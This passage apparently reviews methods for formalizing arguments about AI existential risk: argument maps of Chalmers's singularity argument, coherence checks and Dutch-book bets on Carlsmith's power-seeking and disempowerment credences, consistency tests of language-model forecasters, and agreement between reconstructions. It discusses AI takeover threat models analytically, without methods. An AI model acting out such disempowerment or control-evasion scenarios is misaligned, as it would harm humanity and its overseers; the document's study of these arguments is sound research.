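The calculations are correct once we add the link, but some of the attacks are doubtful. Chalmers's premise includes the words "absent defeaters", so a lack of motivation or a ban would not make it false. These objections attack only the stronger claim that superintelligence will actually follow. Chalmers says resource limits are a borderline case. Diminishing returns is the only one of the four objections that clearly attacks the premise as worded.

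The map also makes Chalmers sound more confident than he is. It shows the objection about motivation as defeated at stage 2, but Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. He attributes the reply to this objection to "a singularity proponent" and says it may well be right if the AI that values building better AI is the first to exceed human intelligence. If that AI comes later, other AI systems may be able to control it.

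Allen and Greaves's complexity brake was a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045, not to Chalmers. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) called their essay the most thoughtful counter-argument to Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, its thesis is that we will not have human-level AI by 2045. In the passages quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves allow that a singularity might one day occur. Chalmers claims only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, so his claim and theirs could both be true.

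A critic who uses Allen and Greaves's complexity brake against the proportionality thesis has to add that it also slows AI systems that design other AI systems, and by enough to cancel out their greater intelligence. Allen and Greaves were writing about people trying to understand the brain. Developers have since built highly capable AI without that understanding, which weakens the original argument but leaves open whether AI systems that design AI will face a similar slowdown.

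### Lara

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, September 2026) presents Lara, a language for writing research claims with their evidence, assumptions and objections. A program checks that the arguments and attacks are well formed, applies the grounded method and gives each claim one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Justified | At least one complete supporting argument survives. |
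| Defeated | There are complete supporting arguments, but objections defeat them all. |
| Contested | No supporting argument wins, but at least one is undecided. |
| Gap | There is no complete supporting argument. |

The amplification premise would be contested at stage 1, justified at stage 2, defeated at stage 3 and contested again at stage 4. The author needs to respond to a "gap" by supplying an argument and to a "defeated" premise by answering an objection.

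Lara makes some critical questions mandatory. In one example, a researcher claims that a new method improves accuracy, and the rules require evidence that the researcher assigned units at random, used a large enough sample and found the effect on other data. If an argument leaves any of these questions open, the checker rejects the whole program. The researcher can leave the argument out, but the claim is then a gap. When He and Liu supply the missing evidence and also enter a recorded failure on different data as an undercut, the verdict changes to defeated. A separate claim, that 0.71 is less than 0.74, remains justified throughout because the objection concerns what the two scores show about the method.

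He and Liu formalized the theory behind Lara in about 117,000 lines of Lean. One theorem is that the verdict computed from the graph always matches a direct reading of the attacks in the source program. They proved three other results on paper rather than in Lean, and they tested the working checker against the Lean version but did not prove the two equivalent. None of this shows that a formula means the same as the accompanying English, or that the evidence is accurate.

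### A debate without measurements

He and Liu's most relevant example is a small debate in the philosophy of mathematics. All its premises are assumptions or positions attributed to philosophers, and arguments about AI risk also often rest on assumptions instead of data.

A realist argues that abstract mathematical objects exist because science cannot do without them. The rules require the realist to explain why being indispensable to science is a reason to believe that something exists, and the program includes an assumed answer. A nominalist undermines the realist's premise by arguing that scientists could do without mathematical objects. A fictionalist undercuts the realist's inference by arguing that mathematics can be useful without being literally true. An objector undercuts the fictionalist's argument, and a reply undercuts the objection.

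Nothing attacks the nominalist's argument or the reply, so we accept both. The reply defeats the objection, which restores the fictionalist's argument. The fictionalist's and nominalist's arguments then both defeat the realist's. If we delete the reply, the fictionalist's claim changes from justified to defeated, but the nominalist's argument still defeats the realist's.

Only a separate dispute remains unresolved, over whether numbers are particular sets or are identified by their role in a structure. The arguments for the two views rebut each other and no other argument attacks either of them, so Lara leaves both undecided.

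The realist loses in He and Liu's program because nobody entered an answer to the nominalist or a further answer to the fictionalist. He and Liu do not suggest that this settles the matter, and philosophers have not agreed to give up realism. To restore realism, someone would have to defeat both opponents, for example by arguing that the nominalist's version covers too little of science and that the fictionalist cannot explain why mathematics works so well.

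### Objections that nobody entered

The same dependence affects every verdict in Dung's framework. One unanswered objection, however weak, defeats an argument, so the outcome may depend on who adds to the map last. On a page about *The Singularity*, the map's author notes that Chalmers later analysed 26 responses to his paper. Any of them could change the result at stage 2.

Researchers may also record few objections to their own work. He and Liu took 60 claims from 27 research records, some based on papers and others written by AI agents, and had a model encode them. The verdict was "gap" for 48 claims, "justified" for nine, "defeated" for three and "contested" for none. The records listed many failed experiments and abandoned approaches, but the encoding produced only three valid attacks. He and Liu could not tell whether the records left out objections or the encoding missed them. Most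 of the gaps may also come from the chosen rules and the encoding rather than from faults in the research.

Lara prevents an author from leaving some conflicts between arguments out of the calculation. Its rules list which statements are contrary to each other, and the checker rejects a program that contains complete arguments for two contrary statements but no attack between them. (Purely deductive steps, which nobody can rebut, are an exception.) But the check cannot find an objection for which nobody has written an argument, and it depends on the list of contraries being right.

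That list can also prevent false conflicts. In another of He and Liu's examples, two findings about a method conflict only if they concern the same data and settings. If the rules treated dates the same way, "no human-level AI by 2045" would not conflict with "human-level AI within centuries".

### Adding strength

A plain framework also treats every attack as all or nothing, while many objections about AI are a matter of degree. Chalmers suggests that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th passes that mark. He illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds about 21%. But if each gain is only 1% smaller than the one before, so that 10% is followed by 9.9%, the 65th generation still passes 100 times human intelligence, even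 though returns are diminishing and the proportionality thesis is false. The objection is correct in this case but should not defeat the conclusion, and an attack arrow cannot distinguish this case from the one where gains halve.

One way to break the deadlock is to rank the arguments. Dstl describes a method that ignores an attack if the attacker ranks below its target. At stage 4, the amplification argument is accepted if the proportionality thesis ranks above the complexity brake, and rejected if the ranking is reversed. However, this ranking is what the two sides disagree about.

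Weighted frameworks give each attack a numerical weight. In one version, users choose how much total weight they are willing to ignore. Suppose that at stage 3 the complexity brake's attack has a weight of 2 and every other attack has a weight of 5. Users can accept the amplification argument if they will ignore a weight of 2, but not if they will ignore only 1. Readers can therefore see how much of the opposing case they would have to disregard to accept an argument, though somebody still has to justify the weights.

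Probabilistic frameworks instead assign each argument a probability of being good enough to count. At stage 2, the grounded method accepts the amplification argument only if all four replies hold. If each reply holds independently with probability 0.8, the argument survives with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, whereas the plain framework accepted it outright. Independence is a strong assumption here, because an AI determined to build a successor might also be good at finding resources and evading a ban. The chance of superintelligence could be well above this argument's 0.41 chance of surviving, since superintelligence might arrive by a route that is not on the map.

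## Checking whether probabilities on an argument map are coherent

When the claims on an argument map have probabilities, a program can check whether they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them. This is useful because people and language models usually estimate each probability separately, and separate estimates often contradict each other.

### Rules for small groups of claims

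*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules that forecasts should obey. The four below matter for argument maps, and each has an invented example of numbers that break it.

| Rule | Formula | Numbers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Takeover by 2070: 0.3. No takeover by 2070: 0.6. |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | Takeover by 2050: 0.10. Takeover by 2070: 0.08. |
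| Conjunction | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | APS systems are feasible: 0.8. Incentives are strong: 0.7. Both: 0.4. |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) P(B given A) + P(not A) P(B given not A) | APS systems: 0.5. Takeover with them: 0.2. Takeover without them: 0. Takeover overall: 0.3. |

In the conjunction example, 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.5, so the probability that both claims are true must be at least 0.5. In the last example, the overall probability of takeover should be 0.1.

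Probabilities can pass all these tests and still be incoherent. Suppose only one of three companies can be the first to build an APS system, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.5. The probabilities for any two companies pass the conjunction rule, because they add up to exactly 1. But all three add up to 1.5, so no probability distribution fits them.

### Testing all the numbers at once

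Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, can find every contradiction of this kind:

1. List every combination of true and false for the claims, leaving out the impossible ones.
2. Give each combination an unknown weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.
3. Turn each stated probability into an equation. If P(A) is 0.3, the weights of the combinations in which A is true add up to 0.3. If P(B given A) is 0.95, the weight of "A and B" is 0.95 times the weight of A.
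4. Have a solver look for weights that satisfy all the equations.

The solver either finds a distribution or proves that there is none. If there is none, it can measure how far off the numbers are by finding the smallest total change that would make them coherent. For the three companies, that change is 0.5.

The number of combinations of true and false doubles with each claim. Carlsmith's six premises have 64 combinations, but 23 claims have more than eight million. Checking a Bayesian network takes less work because its probability tables already determine a distribution. A program can calculate the other probabilities from the tables and compare them with any the author has stated separately. This comparison is stricter, since a network assumes that some variables are independent. If a network treats two claims as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability that both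 are true is 0.25. A stated probability of 0.4 would be coherent with the two individual probabilities but would contradict the network.

### The error in the Carlsmith network

In AMTAIR's fragment of Carlsmith's argument, disempowerment has a probability of 0.208 and catastrophe 0.05, or 0.95 given disempowerment and zero without it. All the figures except the 0.05 determine the weights of the four combinations:

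| Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 × 0.208 ≈ 0.198 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 × 0.208 ≈ 0.010 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0.792 |

Catastrophe therefore has a probability of 0.198, not 0.05, and the solver would report that no distribution fits.

A program cannot identify the wrong number from the fragment alone. We have to check Carlsmith's credences to see that the wrong number is 0.208, which leaves out the fourth and fifth premises and should be about 0.054.

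An automatic repair would probably get this wrong. The table shows the result when a program keeps the conditional probabilities and changes the other two figures as little as possible.

| | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment as printed | 0.208 | 0.05 |
| Smallest total change | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Smallest sum of squared changes | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Carlsmith's credences | 0.054 | 0.051 |

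Minimising the total change replaces the correct figure instead of the wrong one, which almost quadruples the estimated risk. Minimising the squared changes makes both figures more than twice what they should be.

Correcting the 0.208 by hand would not be enough either, because the fragment also makes disempowerment certain if another variable, the scale of power-seeking, is true, and impossible if it is false. The two variables must therefore have the same probability, and anyone who changes one probability has to change the other. *AMTAIR* lists a check of probability consistency among the program's tasks but leaves detecting and resolving inconsistencies to a "future system".

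### Bets that always lose

Another way to show that numbers are incoherent is to find a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann treats the fragment's probabilities as fair prices, so that she will buy or sell a ticket paying $1 if humanity is disempowered for $0.208. She makes four bets:

- **A:** She sells a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, for $0.05.
- **B:** She buys a ticket that pays $0.95 if humanity is disempowered, for 0.95 × $0.208, or about $0.198.
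- **C:** She agrees that if humanity is disempowered, she will pay $0.95 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe.
- **D:** She accepts a free ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe without disempowerment. She thinks this is impossible, so zero is a fair price.

These are her gains and losses in dollars:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment and catastrophe | −0.950 | +0.752 | +0.050 | 0 | −0.148 |
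| Disempowerment only | +0.050 | +0.752 | −0.950 | 0 | −0.148 |
| Catastrophe only | −0.950 | −0.198 | 0 | +1.000 | −0.148 |
| Neither | +0.050 | −0.198 | 0 | 0 | −0.148 |

In effect, Ann sells a bet on catastrophe for 5 cents and buys the same bet back for 19.8 cents, so she loses about 15 cents for every dollar at stake. Nobody could collect the winnings after a real catastrophe, but the bets show that Ann's prices contradict each other.

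### Whether long chains of premises give answers that are too low

Carlsmith's six credences are coherent, but so would be any six numbers between 0 and 1, because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises. For example, six credences of 0.99 would imply a 94% chance of catastrophe and six credences of 0.1 would imply a one-in-a-million chance, and both sets would be coherent.

The main objection to estimates of this kind is that they tend to be too low. Yudkowsky made it in 2016, before Carlsmith's report, and called the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing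 the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such estimates go wrong:

- People don't update enough on the earlier stages. If Trump has already won four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so he is also more likely to win the fifth.
- There may be other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.
- People avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If each of six stages really has a probability of 0.95, the outcome has a probability of 74%. Someone who cautiously says 0.85 each time gets 38%.

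A sceptic can also make an outcome look less likely by listing more stages.

One successful long shot does not show that the method is biased, and Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before calling it a fallacy. A comment on the post quotes someone who recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

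Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems but replies that using fewer premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith restates the argument in terms of what could go right. The chances that each premise is false are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, which together give a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence against bias, because Carlsmith deliberately kept them consistent and each new figure is 100% minus the original. Giving the two versions to different people would be a stronger test.

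It is also unclear how much the third problem affects Carlsmith's result, because avoiding extreme probabilities lowers high credences but raises low ones. Carlsmith's 0.95 for the last premise could not have been much higher, and his two credences of 0.40 are already close to 0.5.

### Premises that depend on a common cause

Failing to update on earlier premises is the more serious problem. If two premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the mean product of their probabilities is 0.25 only when those probabilities vary independently. If they are always both high or both low, the product is either 0.81 or 0.01, and its mean is 0.41. If one is high whenever the other is low, the product is always 0.09.

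Now suppose that three of Carlsmith's premises depend on how hard it is to control AI systems, and that "easy" and "hard" are equally likely. The numbers in this table are invented, but their averages match Carlsmith's credences.

| Premise | Control is easy | Control is hard | Average | Updated on the earlier rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Power-Seeking | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
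| Disempowerment | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.162 |

If Alignment Difficulty is true, the chance that control is hard rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the probability of Power-Seeking from 0.65 to 0.75. If Power-Seeking is also true, the chance that control is hard rises to 85%, which raises the probability of Disempowerment to 0.54. With these updates, the product is 0.162, which is also the mean of the products in the "easy" and "hard" columns. If the other three premises don't depend on how hard control is, the probability of catastrophe is 8.0%, compared with 5.1% if we multiply the averages.

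If the credences 0.65 and 0.40 are averages, Carlsmith's 5% is too low and needs this correction. If Carlsmith has already updated them on the earlier premises, the correction would count the same evidence twice. Carlsmith intends them to be conditional and says that the probability of Power-Seeking "goes up a lot" given the second and third premises, but critics can still doubt that it went up enough. A coherence check can't settle that doubt, because the averages and the updated figures are both coherent.

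### Testing language models as forecasters

Researchers can test whether a forecaster is consistent without waiting for the outcome, which makes such tests attractive for questions about the distant future. Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had a language model write logically related ones, and asked the forecaster each one separately. For example, they might ask a model for the probability that a candidate will win an election and, in another conversation, for the probability that the candidate will lose.

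They measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts under a particular set of market rules. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the researchers count a failure from that value up. It is about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1, it suits small probabilities of catastrophe.

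The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed some of the tests and how closely inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy across the forecasters in the study. The measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | o1-mini failures, website questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
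|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Among the consistency checks, the one for conditional probabilities predicts accuracy best, and arguments like Carlsmith's are made of conditional probabilities. But part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster can also pass the tests for complements and total probability just by always saying 50%.

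Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by adjusting them to be more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules or in accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do well on some tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked forecasts for different outcomes of the same event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000, and found that most models were highly consistent. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule on 0% to 10% of the English questions. But on questions where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases, 28% to 33% of the answers moved the wrong way.

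Training a model for accuracy can make its forecasts more consistent overall while making them less consistent on some tests. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the tests from Paleka and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it to forecast. After training, the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistencies was 15% lower overall and 75% lower for the conjunction rule, but the model was less consistent about complements.

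The results also depend on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one open-weight model violated the complement rule by 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from its first output token, and by 0.122 when it stated the probability in words. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, violated the rule by 0.064, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options still added up to 0.14 too much.

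Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven recent models. In one problem, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them is careful or careless. The correct answers are:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

The first product is the chance that the newspaper is careful times the chance of closure if it is, and the second is the chance that it is careless times the chance of closure if it is. Potash asked each model for each number in a separate conversation and compared its direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models were less consistent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, much of the inconsistency remained when Potash reworded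 the questions, so averaging over several wordings would not remove it.

Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A user can still use inconsistency to identify answers to distrust, but not to choose between the direct answer and the one built up from parts. The answer built up from parts was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so breaking a question into parts doesn't reliably improve a language model's answer, at least on artificial problems like these.

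### Making forecasts consistent and more accurate

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found large inconsistencies in forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web for news. The sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation typically differed from 1 by about 0.22. For a set of three or more mutually exclusive options, the sum typically differed from 1 by about 0.47.

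They show why such forecasts are hard to correct, using a forecast that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both numbers. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first number wrong when it had been right, much as an automatic repair would change the correct 0.05 in the Carlsmith network.

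Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. The table compares this method with others on 1,587 questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the consequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
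| Nearest consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The language model without the training removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some inconsistencies but improved accuracy most. When the trained model did not have access to the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This fits the Carlsmith example, where we had to go back to the source of the numbers to find the wrong one.

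Applying the method to an argument about AI risk would be harder. The method handles complements, mutually exclusive options and claims that imply one another, but not the conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network. Yuan and colleagues also trained their model partly on the known outcomes of past questions, and there are no such outcomes for existential catastrophe.

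## Whether independent reconstructions of the same argument agree

Solvers and coherence checks work on a reconstruction of an argument, not on the original text. If two careful analysts would reconstruct the text differently, a fault in one version may come from the analyst rather than the author. To find out how often reconstructions differ, several analysts have to reconstruct the same text separately and compare the results. Agreement would not prove them right, since they could share a misreading. But if they often disagree, we learn little about the text by checking one formalization.

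### Measuring agreement

Suppose two analysts map the four claims from the earlier argument map of Carlsmith's fifth premise, and draw these arrows:

| Arrow | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| "Waiting" supports "Disempowerment" | Yes | Yes |
| "Correction" attacks "Disempowerment" | Yes | Yes |
| "Cost of caution" attacks "Correction" | Yes | No |
| "Cost of caution" supports "Disempowerment" | No | Yes |

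Analyst A thinks competition between developers will stop people from correcting dangerous systems. Analyst B treats competition as a separate reason to expect disempowerment.

Each of the four claims could point to any of the other three, so there are 12 possible arrows. The analysts agree about ten of them (two that both drew and eight that neither drew), which is 83%. But this figure is flattering, because most possible arrows are absent from any map. Each analyst drew a quarter of the arrows, so if they had placed them at random they would still have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

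κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and works for any number of analysts. A simpler measure is the number of arrows both analysts drew divided by the number at least one of them drew, which here is 2/4, or 50%.

None of these measures shows whether a difference matters. The difference between A's and B's maps matters because it determines whether "Disempowerment" survives under the rule that an unanswered objection defeats its target. In A's map, "Cost of caution" defeats "Correction", so "Disempowerment" survives. In B's map, nothing answers "Correction", so "Correction" defeats "Disempowerment".

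For formulas, we can match up the symbols and ask a solver whether the results are equivalent. Suppose the analysts write:

(∃x Rogue(x)) → Disempowered(humanity)

∀x (PowerSeeker(x) → LosesControl(humanity))

The two formalizations look different, but if Rogue means the same as PowerSeeker and Disempowered means the same as LosesControl, a solver can prove them equivalent. Somebody still has to judge whether the predicates mean the same thing. If one analyst uses two predicates where the other uses one, there may be no exact match.

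### Two maps of one paper

Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR thesis reports a comparison of independent reconstructions of *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). In that paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can raise existential risk indirectly, for example by increasing tension between nuclear powers or spreading misinformation that weakens the response to a pandemic. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer each mapped the paper by hand. Valentin Meyer writes in the thesis's *Preface* that their maps eased a worry that the system's output might just reflect its developer's intuitions.

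The chapter *AMTAIR* reports near-perfect agreement on the main risk factors and their links to near-term AI, but differences of up to 30 percentage points in the probabilities. It explains the differences by vague language, and suggests that readers could take "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 0.4 to 0.7. (The chapter attributes this phrase to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, but it comes from the maps and does not appear in their paper's section on cyber warfare.) Differences of this size matter more in a long argument. Three such steps in a row give a probability of 6% if each is 0.4 and 34% if each is 0.7.

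*Appendix N*, the Bucknall case study, prints both maps without any probabilities. The maps have the same 20 links, and their 15 nodes are in the same order with nearly identical descriptions. Apart from quotation marks, the only difference is that one map has "Corporation" and "Corporations" where the other has "Cooperation" and "Cooperations".

Some of the match comes from the paper itself, which includes a causal diagram and describes the arrows in words. However, the two maps also depart from that diagram in the same ways. Both leave out its links from relations between states to nuclear and biological risk, and from relations between states and corporations to political decision-making. Both also reverse its link from near-term AI to relations between states, listing those relations among the causes of the near-term AI node. The reversal is defensible, since the node stands for near-term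 AI acting as a risk factor, but it is not obvious. These shared departures are better evidence of a common origin than the shared links, because the paper does not explain them.

Two people working separately would be unlikely to write the same fifteen descriptions. One of them may have started from the other's map, or the appendix may print the same map twice by mistake. According to the appendix, one mapper used the name "Corporate_Power", which is in neither printed map, so there may have been another version. The printed maps cannot support the claim that independent analysts found the same structure. The differences in probability suggest that the two did at least some of the work separately, but readers cannot check those differences.

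### Approving a reconstruction and producing one

Koçak and colleagues tested PEEL, which extracts chains of premises from interviews, with two doctoral students. Each student reconstructed the arguments in 30 summaries without seeing PEEL's output, then reviewed PEEL's version. Neither student had any reservation about 196 of PEEL's 200 chains. Koçak and colleagues do not report how closely the students' reconstructions matched each other.

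Approval is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because a text can have many acceptable reconstructions and a reviewer may approve ones they would not have produced. The students had reviewed an earlier version of PEEL on the same 30 summaries. It extracted 109 chains, and they were fully satisfied with 98 of them, though they said it had missed some arguments. They therefore approved 90% of one set of chains and 98% of another that was nearly twice as large.

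People can approve a reconstruction that differs from their own, as one student's comments show. From an interview with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, the student had extracted the conclusion that AI and the internet would concentrate wealth and power. PEEL used this point as a premise for a different conclusion, that debates about aligning artificial general intelligence are a distraction. The student considered this difference reasonable and did not flag it, but a comparison of the two graphs would have counted it as a disagreement.

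In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), two annotators chose the pattern of reasoning behind each of 270 links between claims and initially agreed on 46.3%. When they judged each other's annotations, one accepted 56 of 146 and the other 55. After discussion, they at least partly agreed on 85.9% of the links. Some of the early disagreements were only about wording. For example, one annotator described the thing at stake as "innocent people", which is good, and the other as "innocent people are convicted", which is bad.

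PEEL's appendix also reports how often its language models agreed with each other. These are the figures for existential risk:

| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Decide whether two conclusions conflict | All three models agreed on 86.4% of pairs |
| Find the premises that conflict | Both workers found the same conflict 74.2% of the time, and placed it in exactly the same premises 59.9% of the time |
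| Decide whether a disagreement is a root | Both workers matched the final answer 72.5% of the time |

None of these figures corrects for chance. The final answer to the first question was "yes" for 82% of the pairs, and two workers who each said "yes" to a random 82% would agree about 70% of the time. If the workers agreed on 86.4%, kappa would be about 0.54. The table also has no figure for the extraction stage, where the workers write down the premises and conclusions, even though that stage is the most like reconstructing an argument by hand.

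### Agreement in annotation studies

Researchers who train programs to find arguments in text usually have several people annotate the same passages first. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), three annotators followed 31 pages of guidelines to mark up 80 English essays. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) and *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) report similar studies of school essays and Chinese essays. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues had twelve people annotate the official brochures that Swiss voters receive before a national vote. The agreement figures below are kappas or alphas.

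| Text | Labels, such as "claim" and "premise" | Links |
|---|---|---|
| English essays | 0.64 for claims, 0.83 for premises | 0.71 for support, 0.74 for attack |
| School essays | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Chinese essays | 0.95, for where each unit begins and ends | 0.68 |
| Swiss brochures | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Under one common rule, values above 0.7 allow tentative conclusions, but most of the figures for links are lower. In the English essays, the annotators gave the same answer for 92.3% of possible support links, mainly because most pairs of statements have no link. When one annotator marked a support link, another marked the same one only about 60% of the time. Agreement is lower when the writing is disorganised. In *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture* (2018), annotators of online discussions reached a kappa of 0.42 for links within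 a post on their first attempt.

Agreement on labels between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.23 to 0.86 for the Swiss brochures, which should be easy to annotate because they list the arguments for and against each proposal under separate headings. A study with only two annotators could therefore have found almost any level of agreement from poor to very good. Most of the disagreements were over whether a statement was a claim or a premise. The same difficulty arises with arguments about AI risk, where a statement such as "some deployed systems will seek power" is the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next.

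Annotators find it harder to agree about what a text leaves out. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, asked annotators whether tweets about immigration and covid contained arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one tweet, for example, the writer demands jail for someone who mandated a "useless vaccine", but does not say that mandating it was morally wrong. The annotators had to identify a standard pattern of reasoning and fill the gap so that the conclusion followed. Alpha for their agreement on just whether anything was missing was 0.516.

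That figure doesn't measure whether they supplied the same premise. In an earlier study that Pastor and Oostdijk describe, annotators wrote the missing premises in their own words, and their wording overlapped by 32%. Word overlap understates agreement, since "people would notice in time" and "nobody could miss it" share no words. Still, 32% is far less overlap than in the two AMTAIR maps, whose descriptions are nearly identical.

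Some of this disagreement is useful. Pastor and Oostdijk distinguish inconsistency caused by a difficult task from real differences in how people understand a text. In their early experiments, models trained on the full range of annotators' answers detected missing premises better than those trained only on the majority answer. Valentin Meyer's prompt for AMTAIR suggests comparing several extractions of one document, on the grounds that they will differ where the document is ambiguous.

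### Published versions of the AI risk argument

Someone who sets out to formalize "the argument for existential risk from AI" also has to choose a version.

| Version | Premises | The AI systems in question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six, with credences | Better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and able to plan | About a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
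| Cappelen and colleagues | Two | Able to threaten humanity's survival | AI will destroy humanity within a few thousand years |
| Müller and Cannon | Two | Superintelligent and out of human control | AI poses an existential risk |

Some of these differences arise because Carlsmith made his own argument, as did Cappelen and colleagues, rather than reconstructing a shared text. But the differences still affect which objections apply. Strong evidence that no AI system will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 would refute Carlsmith's fourth premise but barely affect Cappelen and colleagues' argument. Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, which neither of the other versions states as a premise.

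Müller and Cannon reconstructed an argument that others had made, and their version differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. According to *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom relies on a singleton, a single AI powerful enough to suppress all competition, while Müller and Cannon rely on the singularity claim and leave out the instrumental convergence thesis. The map's author nevertheless judges the two arguments to be essentially the same and gives them a shared node for the inference, so Müller and Cannon's objection counts against both. If another mapmaker had used two nodes, the objection would not have counted against Bostrom's version until somebody showed that it applied there too.

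People can misstate an argument even when its premises are numbered. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* attributes six premises to Carlsmith, including "sufficient capability for existential threat", which is not a separate premise in his argument. The chapter's credences multiply to 6.4%, but it gives the overall probability as about 5%.

### The missing experiment

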